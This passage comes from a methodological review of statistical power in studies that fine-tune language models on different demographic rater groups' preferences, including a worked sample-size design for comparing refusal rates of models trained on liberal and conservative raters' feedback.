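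The table compares this study with the others that trained models on people's ratings or choices. If a paper mentions no repeated runs, we assume it had a single run.

| Study | What the researchers randomised or matched | Rater pools | Training runs | Test material | What the p-values or intervals cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerner and colleagues | Random splits of each group's judgments | 1 per group | 20 per group, on overlapping data | A tenth of the judgments in each split | Other splits of the same judgments |
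| Ali and colleagues | Equal numbers of ratings per group, on responses from one set | 1 per group | 1 per group for each of 7 architectures | Number of prompts not reported | Other architectures |
| Four-country project | About 600 pairs per country | 1 per country | 1 per country | Up to 2,556 survey questions | Other survey questions |
| PRISM-X | Every participant judged every model blind | 1, shared by both tuned models | 1 per model | Participants' own prompts, in four rounds | Other participants and conversations |
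| Sana and colleagues | Panel drawn by lottery within US quotas; equal numbers of training steps | 1 panel | 1 per training set for each of 3 model sizes | 3,000 questions, each ranked five times | Other questions and rankings |

The studies variously repeated data splits, architectures, survey questions, judges or rankings. None recruited a second pool of raters from the same group, so their p-values don't account for how the results might differ with other raters.

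The studies also differ in how fair their comparisons are. Sana and colleagues trained every model for 3,538 steps, which is two passes over the full set of 57,750 pairs but about 20 over the panel's 5,737. Models trained on PRISM's own representative US sample made about 12 passes and came second, so repetition could explain the ranking just as well as better representation does. When the team cut training on these two small datasets until the models' weights had moved about as far as the others', the ranking stayed the same, but the models still saw each panel pair about 13 times and each US pair about 7 times. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States.

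A better control would be a model trained for the same number of steps on data from 145 participants drawn at random, without quotas. Repeating the draw several times would also make it possible to estimate pool variance.

### Exaggeration and wrong signs

A small study finds a significant difference only if its estimate happens to be large. In Card and colleagues' example, 65% of people prefer dialogue system B. With a sample of 25, at least 18 people (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant. Every significant result in favour of B therefore overestimates the share of people who prefer it.

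Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this problem in two ways. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The *wrong-sign rate*, which they call the Type S error rate, is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. Both depend on $\lambda$, the true effect divided by the standard error. If estimates follow a bell curve and the true effect is positive,

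$$\text{power}=\Phi(\lambda-1.96)+\Phi(-\lambda-1.96),\qquad \text{wrong-sign rate}=\frac{\Phi(-\lambda-1.96)}{\text{power}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Gelman and Carlin find the exaggeration ratio by simulation, but it also has an exact form:

$$\frac{\lambda\,[\Phi(\lambda-1.96)-\Phi(-\lambda-1.96)]+\phi(\lambda-1.96)+\phi(\lambda+1.96)}{\lambda\times\text{power}},$$

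where $\phi$ is the height of the normal curve.

One example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. In a sample of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, but other research on sex ratios made a true difference above one point very unlikely. Even if the true difference were one point, such a study would have only 6% power. Its significant estimates would be eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

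The same calculation works for trained models. Ali and colleagues found a toxicity difference of 0.035 between models trained on women's and men's ratings, with a standard error of 0.0113 if the printed p-value is right. If the true difference were 0.015, $\lambda$ would be 1.33 and power would be about 26%. Only estimates above 0.022 ($1.96\times0.0113$) in size would be significant, and those would average 0.029, about 1.9 times the true difference.

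Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed true effect come from outside the study, because a significant estimate is itself likely to be too large. For rater groups there is hardly any outside evidence, so it makes sense to try a range:

| True difference | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong-sign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7% | 0.027 | 5.4 | 11% |
| 0.010 | 14% | 0.028 | 2.8 | 1.5% |
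| 0.015 | 26% | 0.029 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 0.020 | 42% | 0.030 | 1.5 | below 0.1% |
| 0.032 | 81% | 0.036 | 1.1 | practically zero |

In the first four rows, the true difference quadruples while the average significant estimate barely changes. Wrong signs are a serious risk only when power is below about 10%, but exaggeration is already a problem below 50%.

These figures leave out pool variance. Adding the earlier rough guess of 0.011 for the gender comparison raises the standard error to about 0.016. With a true difference of 0.015, power then falls to 16% and the exaggeration ratio rises to 2.6.

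### Correcting an estimate for selection

Dividing the estimate of 0.035 by the exaggeration ratio of 1.9 would be wrong, because the ratio is an average over all significant results, including those that barely pass the threshold. Partly for this reason, Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, prefer two other figures. The *critical effect size* is the smallest estimate that would be significant, here 0.022. A *bias-adjusted effect size* corrects the estimate the study obtained.

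One way to make this correction is to find the true effect at which significant estimates would, on average, equal the observed one. With a standard error of 0.0113, the estimate of 0.035 shrinks only to about 0.031, because it lies well above the significance threshold. With a standard error of 0.016, it shrinks to about 0.010. The size of the correction therefore depends mostly on pool variance, which the study did not measure. Both corrected figures assume that the team would not have reported a non-significant result. If the team would have reported it, no correction for this kind of selection is needed.

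Gelman replies in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (Lakens, 2025) that he still recommends the calculations to other researchers but seldom uses them himself, because he rarely selects results by their significance. The two sides agree that such selection inflates effect estimates and disagree mainly about which statistic researchers should use to deal with it.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to reflect a real effect, as *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) emphasises for neuroscience. Suppose that one in five of the group differences tested is real and the rest are zero. Then 80% of significant results are real when power is 80%, but only about 57% are when power is 26%. According to the blog Replication Index, Button and colleagues found a median power of 21% across 730 studies, which corresponds to an exaggeration ratio of about 2.2.

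Card and colleagues found similar problems in language-model research. They collected claims of record performance on standard language tests and estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, the average claimed improvement was 0.63 percentage points, below the minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points against the best model of the time.

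### Choosing among groups and outcomes

A study can compare raters by gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country, and measure toxicity, refusals, tone and other outcomes. With 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level and no true differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 54%.

Choosing the largest of several estimates exaggerates the effect even without a significance test. Suppose that 15 independent comparisons all have a true difference of 0.015 and a standard error of 0.0113. The largest of the 15 estimates will average about 0.035, more than twice the true difference. Real outcomes are correlated, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

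Ali and colleagues chose their three comparisons after seeing which of the 70 demographic coefficients in the human ratings were significant, but they did not simply take the largest. They chose toxicity and emotional awareness to cover both harm avoidance and social understanding. They trained no models on sensitivity, although Black raters had 58% higher odds than white raters of giving a better mark for it, a larger gap than the 44% for emotional awareness. Their selection was therefore less extreme than picking the biggest effects.

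Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one main comparison and one main outcome before they see any data. They can also report every comparison and correct for the total number, including those they tried and dropped.

### One significant result and one non-significant result

Suppose that rater gender changes a model's refusal rate by 3.0 percentage points and rater politics changes it by 1.5, each with a standard error of 1.2. The effect of gender is significant (p = 0.01) and the effect of politics is not (p = 0.21), but this does not show that gender matters more. The difference between the two effects is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7 if the errors are independent, so it is not significant (p = 0.38).

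This pattern is common when power is low. If two effects are equal and each test has 26% power, exactly one will be significant in about 38% of studies.

Ali and colleagues conclude from three significant differences and three non-significant ones that rater groups affect only one quality. To support this conclusion, they would have to put both qualities on a common scale and test whether the effects on them differ.

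### Differences between subgroups

The claim that gender matters more among conservatives than among liberals is about an *interaction*, a difference between two differences. Detecting an interaction requires a much larger sample than detecting a simple group difference.

Take $N$ independent units with variance $\sigma^2$, half from women and half from men. For a study of ratings the units are people, and for a study of trained models they are rater pools. The difference between women and men has the variance $4\sigma^2/N$. If half of each gender is conservative, the gender difference among conservatives rests on only $N/2$ units and has the variance $8\sigma^2/N$. The same is true among liberals, so the difference between the two gender differences has the variance

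$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{N}=\frac{16\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The standard error of an interaction is twice as large as that of the simple gender difference. Detecting an interaction of the same size therefore takes four times as many units, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many. If ten rater pools per gender are enough to detect the simple difference, the same-size interaction needs 40 per gender and the half-size one needs 160. Small subgroups raise these numbers further, because the smallest subgroup contributes the most to the variance.

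Sana and colleagues report that the benefit of representative feedback grows with model size, which is a claim about an interaction. They gave one model all participants' preferences, weighted by each person's chance of selection for the panel. On average, this model beat 0.038 more rival models per ranking than the unweighted model did at 1 billion parameters, and 0.076 more at 8 billion. The published intervals imply that this increase of 0.038 has a standard error of about 0.02, so it falls just short of significance. Those intervals treat five rankings of the same question as independent and leave out variation between training runs.

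The panel model's advantage over the model trained on PRISM's US sample grew much more, from 0.16 to 0.34. Noise in the rankings cannot explain that increase, but one training run at each size is not enough to show that model size caused it.

### Comparing reward models that different developers trained

Training models is expensive, so some researchers study reward models that others have released. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them on multiple-choice survey questions. Each reward model scored every possible answer, and a softmax function turned the scores into percentages:

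$$P(\text{answer }a)=\frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{\sum_{c}e^{r(q,c)}}.$$

Yang compared these percentages with the share of people in each demographic group who chose each answer. An alignment score of 1 means a perfect match.

Alignment scores depended much more on the reward model than on the group. Across all PRISM respondents, alignment ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another. The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On 493 questions from American surveys, the seven models' rankings of 60 groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and a Friedman test for differences between the groups gave p < 0.001. The models matched less-educated people from the American South best. On tests of stereotypes, however, every model behaved differently.

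None of this shows how raters affect reward models, because the seven models came from several developers and differ in base model, training data and methods as well as in whose judgments they learned from. Yang trained no models and does not attribute the differences to particular rater groups. Eisenstein and colleagues had also shown that reward models trained on the same human comparisons can disagree substantially even when only their pretraining seeds differ.

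The alignment scores depend on how widely a reward model spreads its scores. Suppose that 65% of a group chooses the first of two answers, and that two reward models also prefer it. A model that scores this answer 1 point higher than the other gives it a 73% probability, for an alignment of 0.92. A model that scores it 4 points higher gives it 98%, for an alignment of 0.67.

In RLHF, both the order and the spread of reward scores can affect the trained policy, as Razin and colleagues' experiment showed. Yang's argument that any two reward models with the same rankings would produce the same policy therefore does not hold in general.

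The consistent order of the groups could be partly an artefact too. A reward model that scores all answers almost equally will best match groups whose opinions are evenly divided, whatever its raters thought. Comparing the groups with a baseline that gives every answer the same percentage would show how much of the order this explains. The p-value and the average correlation are also the same evidence in two forms, because one can calculate the Friedman statistic from the correlation when the rankings are complete. The test treats the groups as separate, although the same respondents are grouped once by age, again by income, and so on.

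### Replications

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat any of the comparisons in the first table with new raters from the same groups. The closest recent work is on whether a language model judges text more like a group's members when its prompt describes them. It involves no training on the members' feedback, so it can't confirm or refute the findings about trained models.

A change in a model's behaviour may still not reflect the group's views. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), the models' politeness ratings were too low, and adding a demographic profile to the prompt generally raised them, bringing them closer to people's ratings. But only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which that group differs from the average, about as many as expected by chance. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that including all the recorded characteristics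 at once made every model agree substantially less with human ratings of sentiment.

### In defence of small studies

Consistent results across architectures are evidence that a difference is not a quirk of one model. If seven architectures gave independent results and there were no true difference, all seven would point in the same direction in only 1 of 64 studies.

But results from architectures that share raters are not independent. If half of the variance in each architecture's result comes from which raters took part, all seven results would be in the same direction in a quarter of studies even if the two groups had identical preferences. Agreement between architectures would be better evidence of a difference between the groups if each architecture were trained on different raters from each group.

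Small effects can matter at scale. If a chatbot gives 100 million responses a day, a change of 1.5 percentage points affects 1.5 million of them. This is a good reason to study small effects, but it does not make a noisy estimate more accurate, and a decision based on scale needs an estimate with the right sign and roughly the right size. A realistic change in recruitment would also have a smaller effect than the difference between two single-group models. Raising the share of women among the raters from 40% to 50% is a tenth of the change from an all-male to an all-female pool. If the effect is proportional, a difference of 1.5 points between the single-group models becomes 0.15 points.

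An effect can be real even if the study that found it had low power. With a true difference of 0.015 and a standard error of 0.0113, an exact repeat of the study would fail to reach significance 74% of the time. One failed replication of the same size would therefore be weak evidence against the original claim. A replication should be large enough to detect an effect well below the published estimate.

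But low power is not evidence of an effect either. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers often use it to explain away non-significant findings. The four-country project, for example, was too small to rule out that raters' nationality influences a model's opinions, but its small size is no reason to believe that it does.

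## A worked design: how many raters, comparisons and training runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether feedback from liberals and feedback from conservatives produce models that refuse borderline requests at different rates. Raters in both groups compare the same pairs of responses. The researcher then uses DPO to fine-tune copies of one starting model, each on the comparisons from one rater pool, and measures how often each copy refuses.

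Every input to the calculation is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters choose the more cautious response | 55% in one group, 50% in the other | Smallest difference in preferences worth finding |
| Comparisons per rater | 25 | One short session |
| Intraclass correlation of a rater's choices | 0.05 | Raters' personal rates then have a standard deviation of about 11 points |
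| Difference in refusal rate between the groups' models | 0.03 | Slightly below the differences that Ali and colleagues reported, which may be exaggerated |
| Standard deviation between pools of 138 raters | 0.01 | Close to the rough guesses for Ali and colleagues' data |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.02 | Above most DPO benchmark results, below the Greek models |
| Standard deviation from evaluation | 0.01 | About 1,600 independent prompts if models refuse 20% of them |

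The difference of 0.03 is the least certain of these. If raters choose the cautious response 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule gives it a reward advantage of 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, this would take an ideal policy from refusing 20% of requests to refusing 65%. Real training can fall far short of the ideal, and nobody seems to have measured by how much for refusals.

### Raters and comparisons

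The rating stage asks only whether the two groups' choices differ. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the formula for comparing two percentages when observations come in clusters. Here each rater is a cluster of $m$ comparisons, and each group needs

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\times\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

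comparisons. With 55% and 50%, the fraction comes to about 1,560, which is the number of independent comparisons per group. The bracket on the right is the design effect, which equals 2.2 for 25 comparisons per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.05. The total rises to about 3,430 comparisons, or 138 raters per group.

The next table shows how many raters each group needs under other assumptions:

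| Comparisons per rater | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 10 | 171 | 227 | 297 |
| 25 | 78 | 138 | 213 |
| 100 | 32 | 93 | 171 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 78 | 156 |

The bottom row follows from a check that Hemming and colleagues recommend for trials with a fixed number of clusters. The smallest number of clusters that can work is the number of independent observations needed multiplied by the intraclass correlation. With a correlation of 0.05, a study with 70 raters per group cannot reach 80% power, however many comparisons the raters make.

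In medical trials, the correlation between patients at the same clinic is often below 0.03, according to *Sample size calculations for pilot cluster-randomised controlled trial*. One rater's repeated choices may well be more strongly correlated.

Some raters will also make more or fewer than 25 comparisons. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, suggest adding 25% more clusters to protect against unequal cluster sizes, which would mean 173 raters per group. The calculations below use 138.

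### Choosing which responses to compare

The five-point difference is an average over all the pairs raters see. Suppose the groups differ by ten points on half the pairs and not at all on the rest. A study that used only the contested half would compare 60% with 50%. It would need about 850 comparisons from 34 raters per group, a quarter of the original number.

Ordinary methods of generating responses may produce few contested pairs. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between chatbot responses that they had curated to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression.

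Most preference datasets contain responses that models generated independently of each other. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four such responses included one that leaned towards traditional values. Only 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. Raters who would have preferred such a response usually could not choose one.

Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", and the two figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method *negatively correlated sampling* because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

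The choice of responses also affected training. The team took the opening prompts from PRISM and had a GPT-4o judge pick the response that better matched a given value. They fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO. The same judge then compared the fine-tuned models' responses with those of the original models. The fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time after training on negatively correlated responses, but little more often than chance after training on independently generated ones.

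An automated judge made the choices in this experiment and applied one value to every pair, whereas a real group may favour that value in only 55% of comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that poorly chosen responses can block transmission almost completely, but it does not show how large the difference would be between models trained on two human groups' choices.

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median participant made 67 comparisons. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, two groups of 500 people making 67 comparisons each would give a minimum detectable effect of about 2.2 percentage points. A researcher could therefore use the dataset to look for differences in preferences between groups before recruiting anyone.

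The dataset is less useful for finding individual contested pairs. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts, but with five from each group, the difference between groups has a standard error of about 32 points. Averaging over many prompts on one topic would be more informative.

The researcher should choose topics using one set of raters and measure the difference with new ones, to avoid exaggerating it. A difference found with contested pairs shows that rater groups *can* change a model, but the effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary mix of pairs.

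### Pools and runs

For the trained models, the assumed standard deviations go into the variance formula for $S$ pools per group and $K$ runs per pool:

$$\mathrm{Var}=2\left[\frac{0.01^2}{S}+\frac{0.02^2+0.01^2}{S\times K}\right].$$

With one pool and one run per group, the standard error is 0.035, larger than the difference, and power is 14%. Ten runs on the same pool raise power to 41%. Unlimited runs raise it only to 56%, even if the researcher knows the pool variance.

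When there are few pools, the correct analysis averages the runs within each pool and uses a t-test to compare the pool averages. With this analysis, 11 pools with one run each give 78% power, and five pools with three runs each give 72%. The normal approximation overstates the power of both designs, putting it at 80% or more.

Adding one pool per group solves the problem in both cases. Some formulas that Rutterford and colleagues collected add one cluster per group for the same reason.

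The table shows the fewest runs that give 80% power for each number of pools. It assumes that a pool costs $3,200, enough for 3,450 comparisons at two minutes each and $28 an hour, the lowest rate that Zhang and colleagues paid. The two prices used for a run are hypothetical and include training and evaluation.

| Pools per group | Runs per pool | Models per group | Raters per group | Cost per group at $100 a run | Cost per group at $1,000 a run |
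|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 36 | 552 | $16,400 | $48,800 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 690 | $18,500 | $41,000 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 828 | $21,000 | $37,200 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 1,104 | $27,200 | $41,600 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1,656 | $39,600 | $50,400 |

If training is cheap, it makes sense to recruit few pools and train many models on each. At $1,000 a run, the cheapest design has six pools per group and three runs per pool. Across both groups, it takes 1,656 raters, 41,400 comparisons and 36 trained models.

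With three pools per group, power stays just below 80% even with unlimited runs. Three pools are also too few for a simple randomisation test, which compares the real result with every other way of labelling the pools. Six pools can form two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Eight pools can form two groups of four in 70 ways, which allows a p-value of 0.03. Hemming and Taljaard therefore give four clusters per group as the minimum.

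The six-pool design has six times as many raters per group as the rating stage needs. With 828 raters per group, the researcher could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points in the groups' choices. Detecting a difference between the trained models takes more raters because variation between runs and evaluation error add noise, and the researcher has only a few pools to estimate that noise from.

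### Dividing the same raters into pools

A researcher who already knew the pool variance could use one large pool per group. Quadrupling the pool from 138 to 552 raters halves the pool standard deviation to 0.005, and about 16 runs per group then give 80% power. The six-pool design needs 276 more raters and two more runs per group, but it lets the researcher estimate the pool variance instead of guessing it.

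Dividing the same raters into more pools improves only the estimate of the standard error, not the standard error itself. In the next table, every design has 828 raters and 18 runs per group, and every design has the same true standard error of 0.0094:

| Pools per group | Raters per pool | Runs per pool | Comparisons per model | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 828 | 18 | 20,700 | No valid test |
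| 2 | 414 | 9 | 10,350 | 42% |
| 3 | 276 | 6 | 6,900 | 67% |
| 6 | 138 | 3 | 3,450 | 82% |
| 9 | 92 | 2 | 2,300 | 85% |
| 18 | 46 | 1 | 1,150 | 87% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first six pools. Going from six to 18 adds only five percentage points of power and leaves each model with a third as much data. If the smaller training sets weakened transmission by roughly a tenth, that gain would disappear. Six pools are a reasonable compromise, and each model would still learn from almost six times as many pairs as the models in the four-country project.

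The assumed pool standard deviation of one percentage point is consistent with the rating stage. With 138 raters making 25 comparisons each, the share of cautious choices has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If a five-point difference in choices becomes a three-point difference in refusals, rater sampling alone would give the models' refusal rates a standard deviation of about 0.8 points (0.6 × 1.3). The assumed value is slightly higher, which leaves some room for other preferences that affect refusals indirectly.

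### Other assumptions

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the number of pools per group for 80% power, using the t-distribution:

| Changed input | Pools with one run each | Pools with three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| True difference 0.015 instead of 0.03 | 43 | 20 |
| True difference 0.05 | 5 | 4 |
| Standard deviation between pools 0.005 instead of 0.01 | 11 | 5 |
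| Standard deviation between pools 0.02 | 17 | 11 |
| Standard deviation between runs 0.01 instead of 0.02 | 7 | 5 |
| Standard deviation between runs 0.04 | 33 | 13 |
| Standard deviation from evaluation 0.02 instead of 0.01 | 17 | 8 |

The size of the true difference matters most. If it is 0.015, the study needs 20 pools with three runs each, or 2,760 raters and 60 models per group. Extra runs help a lot when run variance is high, but they help less when pools vary a lot.

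These calculations assume that results follow a bell curve, which isn't true if training sometimes fails. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation, which can handle such cases. For this design, the researcher would draw a random effect for each pool, run and evaluation, add the assumed group difference, and carry out the planned t-test. Power is the share of several thousand simulated studies that find a significant difference in the assumed direction.

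If one run in 20 fails and a failure raises the refusal rate by 0.10, failures add $0.05\times0.95\times0.10^2\approx0.0005$ to the variance of a single run. This doubles the combined variance from runs and evaluation, so the study would need about nine pools instead of six, with three runs each.

### Placebo splits

Randomly reassigning raters to artificial groups would give a better test of Lerner and colleagues' classifiers, and it also works for policies. Each such reassignment is a *placebo split*.

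Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to ratings in *GRASP*, which measured how much raters agree within a demographic group and with people outside it. To test whether a result was significant, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, kept each rater's ratings together, and counted how often the shuffled groups gave a more extreme result than the real ones. They also reported which results remained significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

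In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict how each of 5,002 people had rated online comments for toxicity. Some classifiers had extra layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. In the control version, random groups of about the same size shared these layers instead. Classifiers with real groups never predicted ratings significantly better than those with random groups. For women, for example, the average score was 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

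This control separates the effect of group information from the effect of a larger model. But every classifier had a separate output layer for each person, so it could learn individual habits without knowing the group. The result does not rule out a difference between models trained only on women's judgments and models trained only on men's.

For trained policies, a placebo comparison would work like this:

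1. Combine the 1,656 raters and assign each one at random to artificial group X or Y, with all of that person's comparisons.
2. Divide each artificial group into six pools of 138, as in the real study.
3. Train three models on each pool with the same settings and test them on the same prompts.
4. Calculate the difference between the average refusal rates of X and Y.
5. Repeat with new random assignments, and count how many placebo differences are at least as large as the real one, ignoring the sign.

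With $B$ placebo splits, of which $b$ match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

Nineteen splits are the minimum for a p-value of 0.05. At 36 models each, they would require 684 more models.

With six pools per group, the randomisation test is an alternative that doesn't require training any more models. There are 924 ways to divide the 12 existing pools into two sets of six, and the researcher can compare the real difference between the groups with the difference under each division.

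Placebo splits are more useful for existing datasets with only one pool per group, where reshuffling the raters is informative but relabelling the two pools isn't. They make the test valid but do not add power. With 138 raters per group and one run per model, placebo differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.035, so a real difference of 0.03 would be too small to detect reliably. The researcher would have to average several runs for the real split and for every placebo split.

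A real difference that clearly exceeds the placebo differences is evidence that the groups' feedback affects the model differently, but it doesn't show why. For example, conservatives might be older on average or more consistent in their choices. Recruiting pools with the same mix of ages, genders and countries in both groups would remove some of these alternative explanations and could reduce the variance between pools.

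### Cheaper gains in precision

Some standard ways to make clustered trials more precise do not work here. Hemming and Taljaard recommend giving each cluster both treatments in turn where possible, or at least measuring the outcome beforehand. But raters cannot switch from liberal to conservative midway through the study, and measuring the models before training adds no precision because they all start as identical copies.

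Testing every model on the same prompts takes no extra work and can make comparisons more precise. For example, if two models each refuse 20% of requests and make the same decision on 90% of prompts, testing both on the same 500 or so prompts measures the difference in their refusal rates as precisely as testing each on its own set of 1,600.

A test with 5,000 prompts would be safer, because extra runs do not remove group differences specific to the chosen prompts, and automatic evaluation is usually cheap. In this example, that many prompts would keep the error from the choice of prompts below about 0.005.

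The researcher can also pair each liberal pool with a conservative pool and train both models with the same seeds. If a seed affects the two models similarly, part of the run variance cancels. However, an analysis of six matched pairs has only five degrees of freedom instead of ten, so matching has to remove at least 22% of the variance to be worthwhile. Run variance is half of the total in the six-pool design, so if nothing else cancelled, the chance variation between runs would have to correlate at about 0.44 across the two models. It is unclear whether a shared seed produces a correlation that high when the training data differ, but a pilot could check.

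Before training any policies, the researcher can train one reward model on each pool, have it score several thousand new pairs of responses, and measure the average gap between the scores of the more cautious and less cautious responses. If one group chooses the more cautious response 55% of the time and the other 50%, this gap should differ between the groups by about 0.20. With six pools per group, rater sampling would give that difference a standard error of only about 0.03, although variation between training runs would add to it.

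If the reward models show no difference, there is little reason to train policies, especially with RLHF, where policy training is the expensive stage. The researcher should first check that each reward model predicts held-out choices from its own pool better than chance.

### A pilot to estimate the variances

The standard deviations in this design are guesses, so a pilot study should come first to measure variation and find practical problems. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that pilots are not large enough to detect effects, and that the popular rule of 12 participants per group is based on the precision of the variance estimate.

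A pilot could use six pools from just one of the groups, with three runs on each. If the assumptions are right, the combined standard deviation from runs and evaluation is 0.022, and the 18 models would give a 95% interval for it of about 0.016 to 0.037.

Pool variance is much harder to estimate. The researcher has to subtract the noise within pools from the variation between pool averages, and the standard error of the result would be almost twice the pool variance. Pilots of clustered medical trials have the same weakness, with an average of eight clusters, which *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* describes as too few for reasonably precise estimates of key proportions.

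The t-test depends only on the total variation between pool averages, so the researcher does not need to know how much of it comes from the raters. The true standard deviation of these averages is 0.016 under the assumptions, but estimating it from six pools would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.010 to 0.040. A cautious researcher could plan for the upper limit of a one-sided 80% interval, about 0.024. The main study would then need 11 pools per group instead of six.

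The pilot's six pools can become part of the main study if the training method stays the same and the researcher uses only the spread of their refusal rates, not the average, to choose the final sample size.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Card and colleagues advise researchers to write an analysis plan and calculate power before they collect human judgments. In this study, the plan would specify liberals versus conservatives as the main comparison, the refusal rate as the main outcome and the pool as the unit of analysis. It would also state the number of pools and runs, the test prompts, the automatic judge and the smallest difference that matters. Publishing the plan with a date, known as *preregistration*, lets readers check whether the researcher followed it.

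The plan also needs a rule for failed training runs, because a researcher who sees the results first might discard an odd run when it weakens the expected difference and keep it when it strengthens it. The plan could require a new seed for any run in which more than 10% of answers don't follow the requested format, whichever group's raters supplied the data. The researcher should still report every failure, because one group's comparisons may cause more of them, and excluding those runs would hide a real effect of the feedback.
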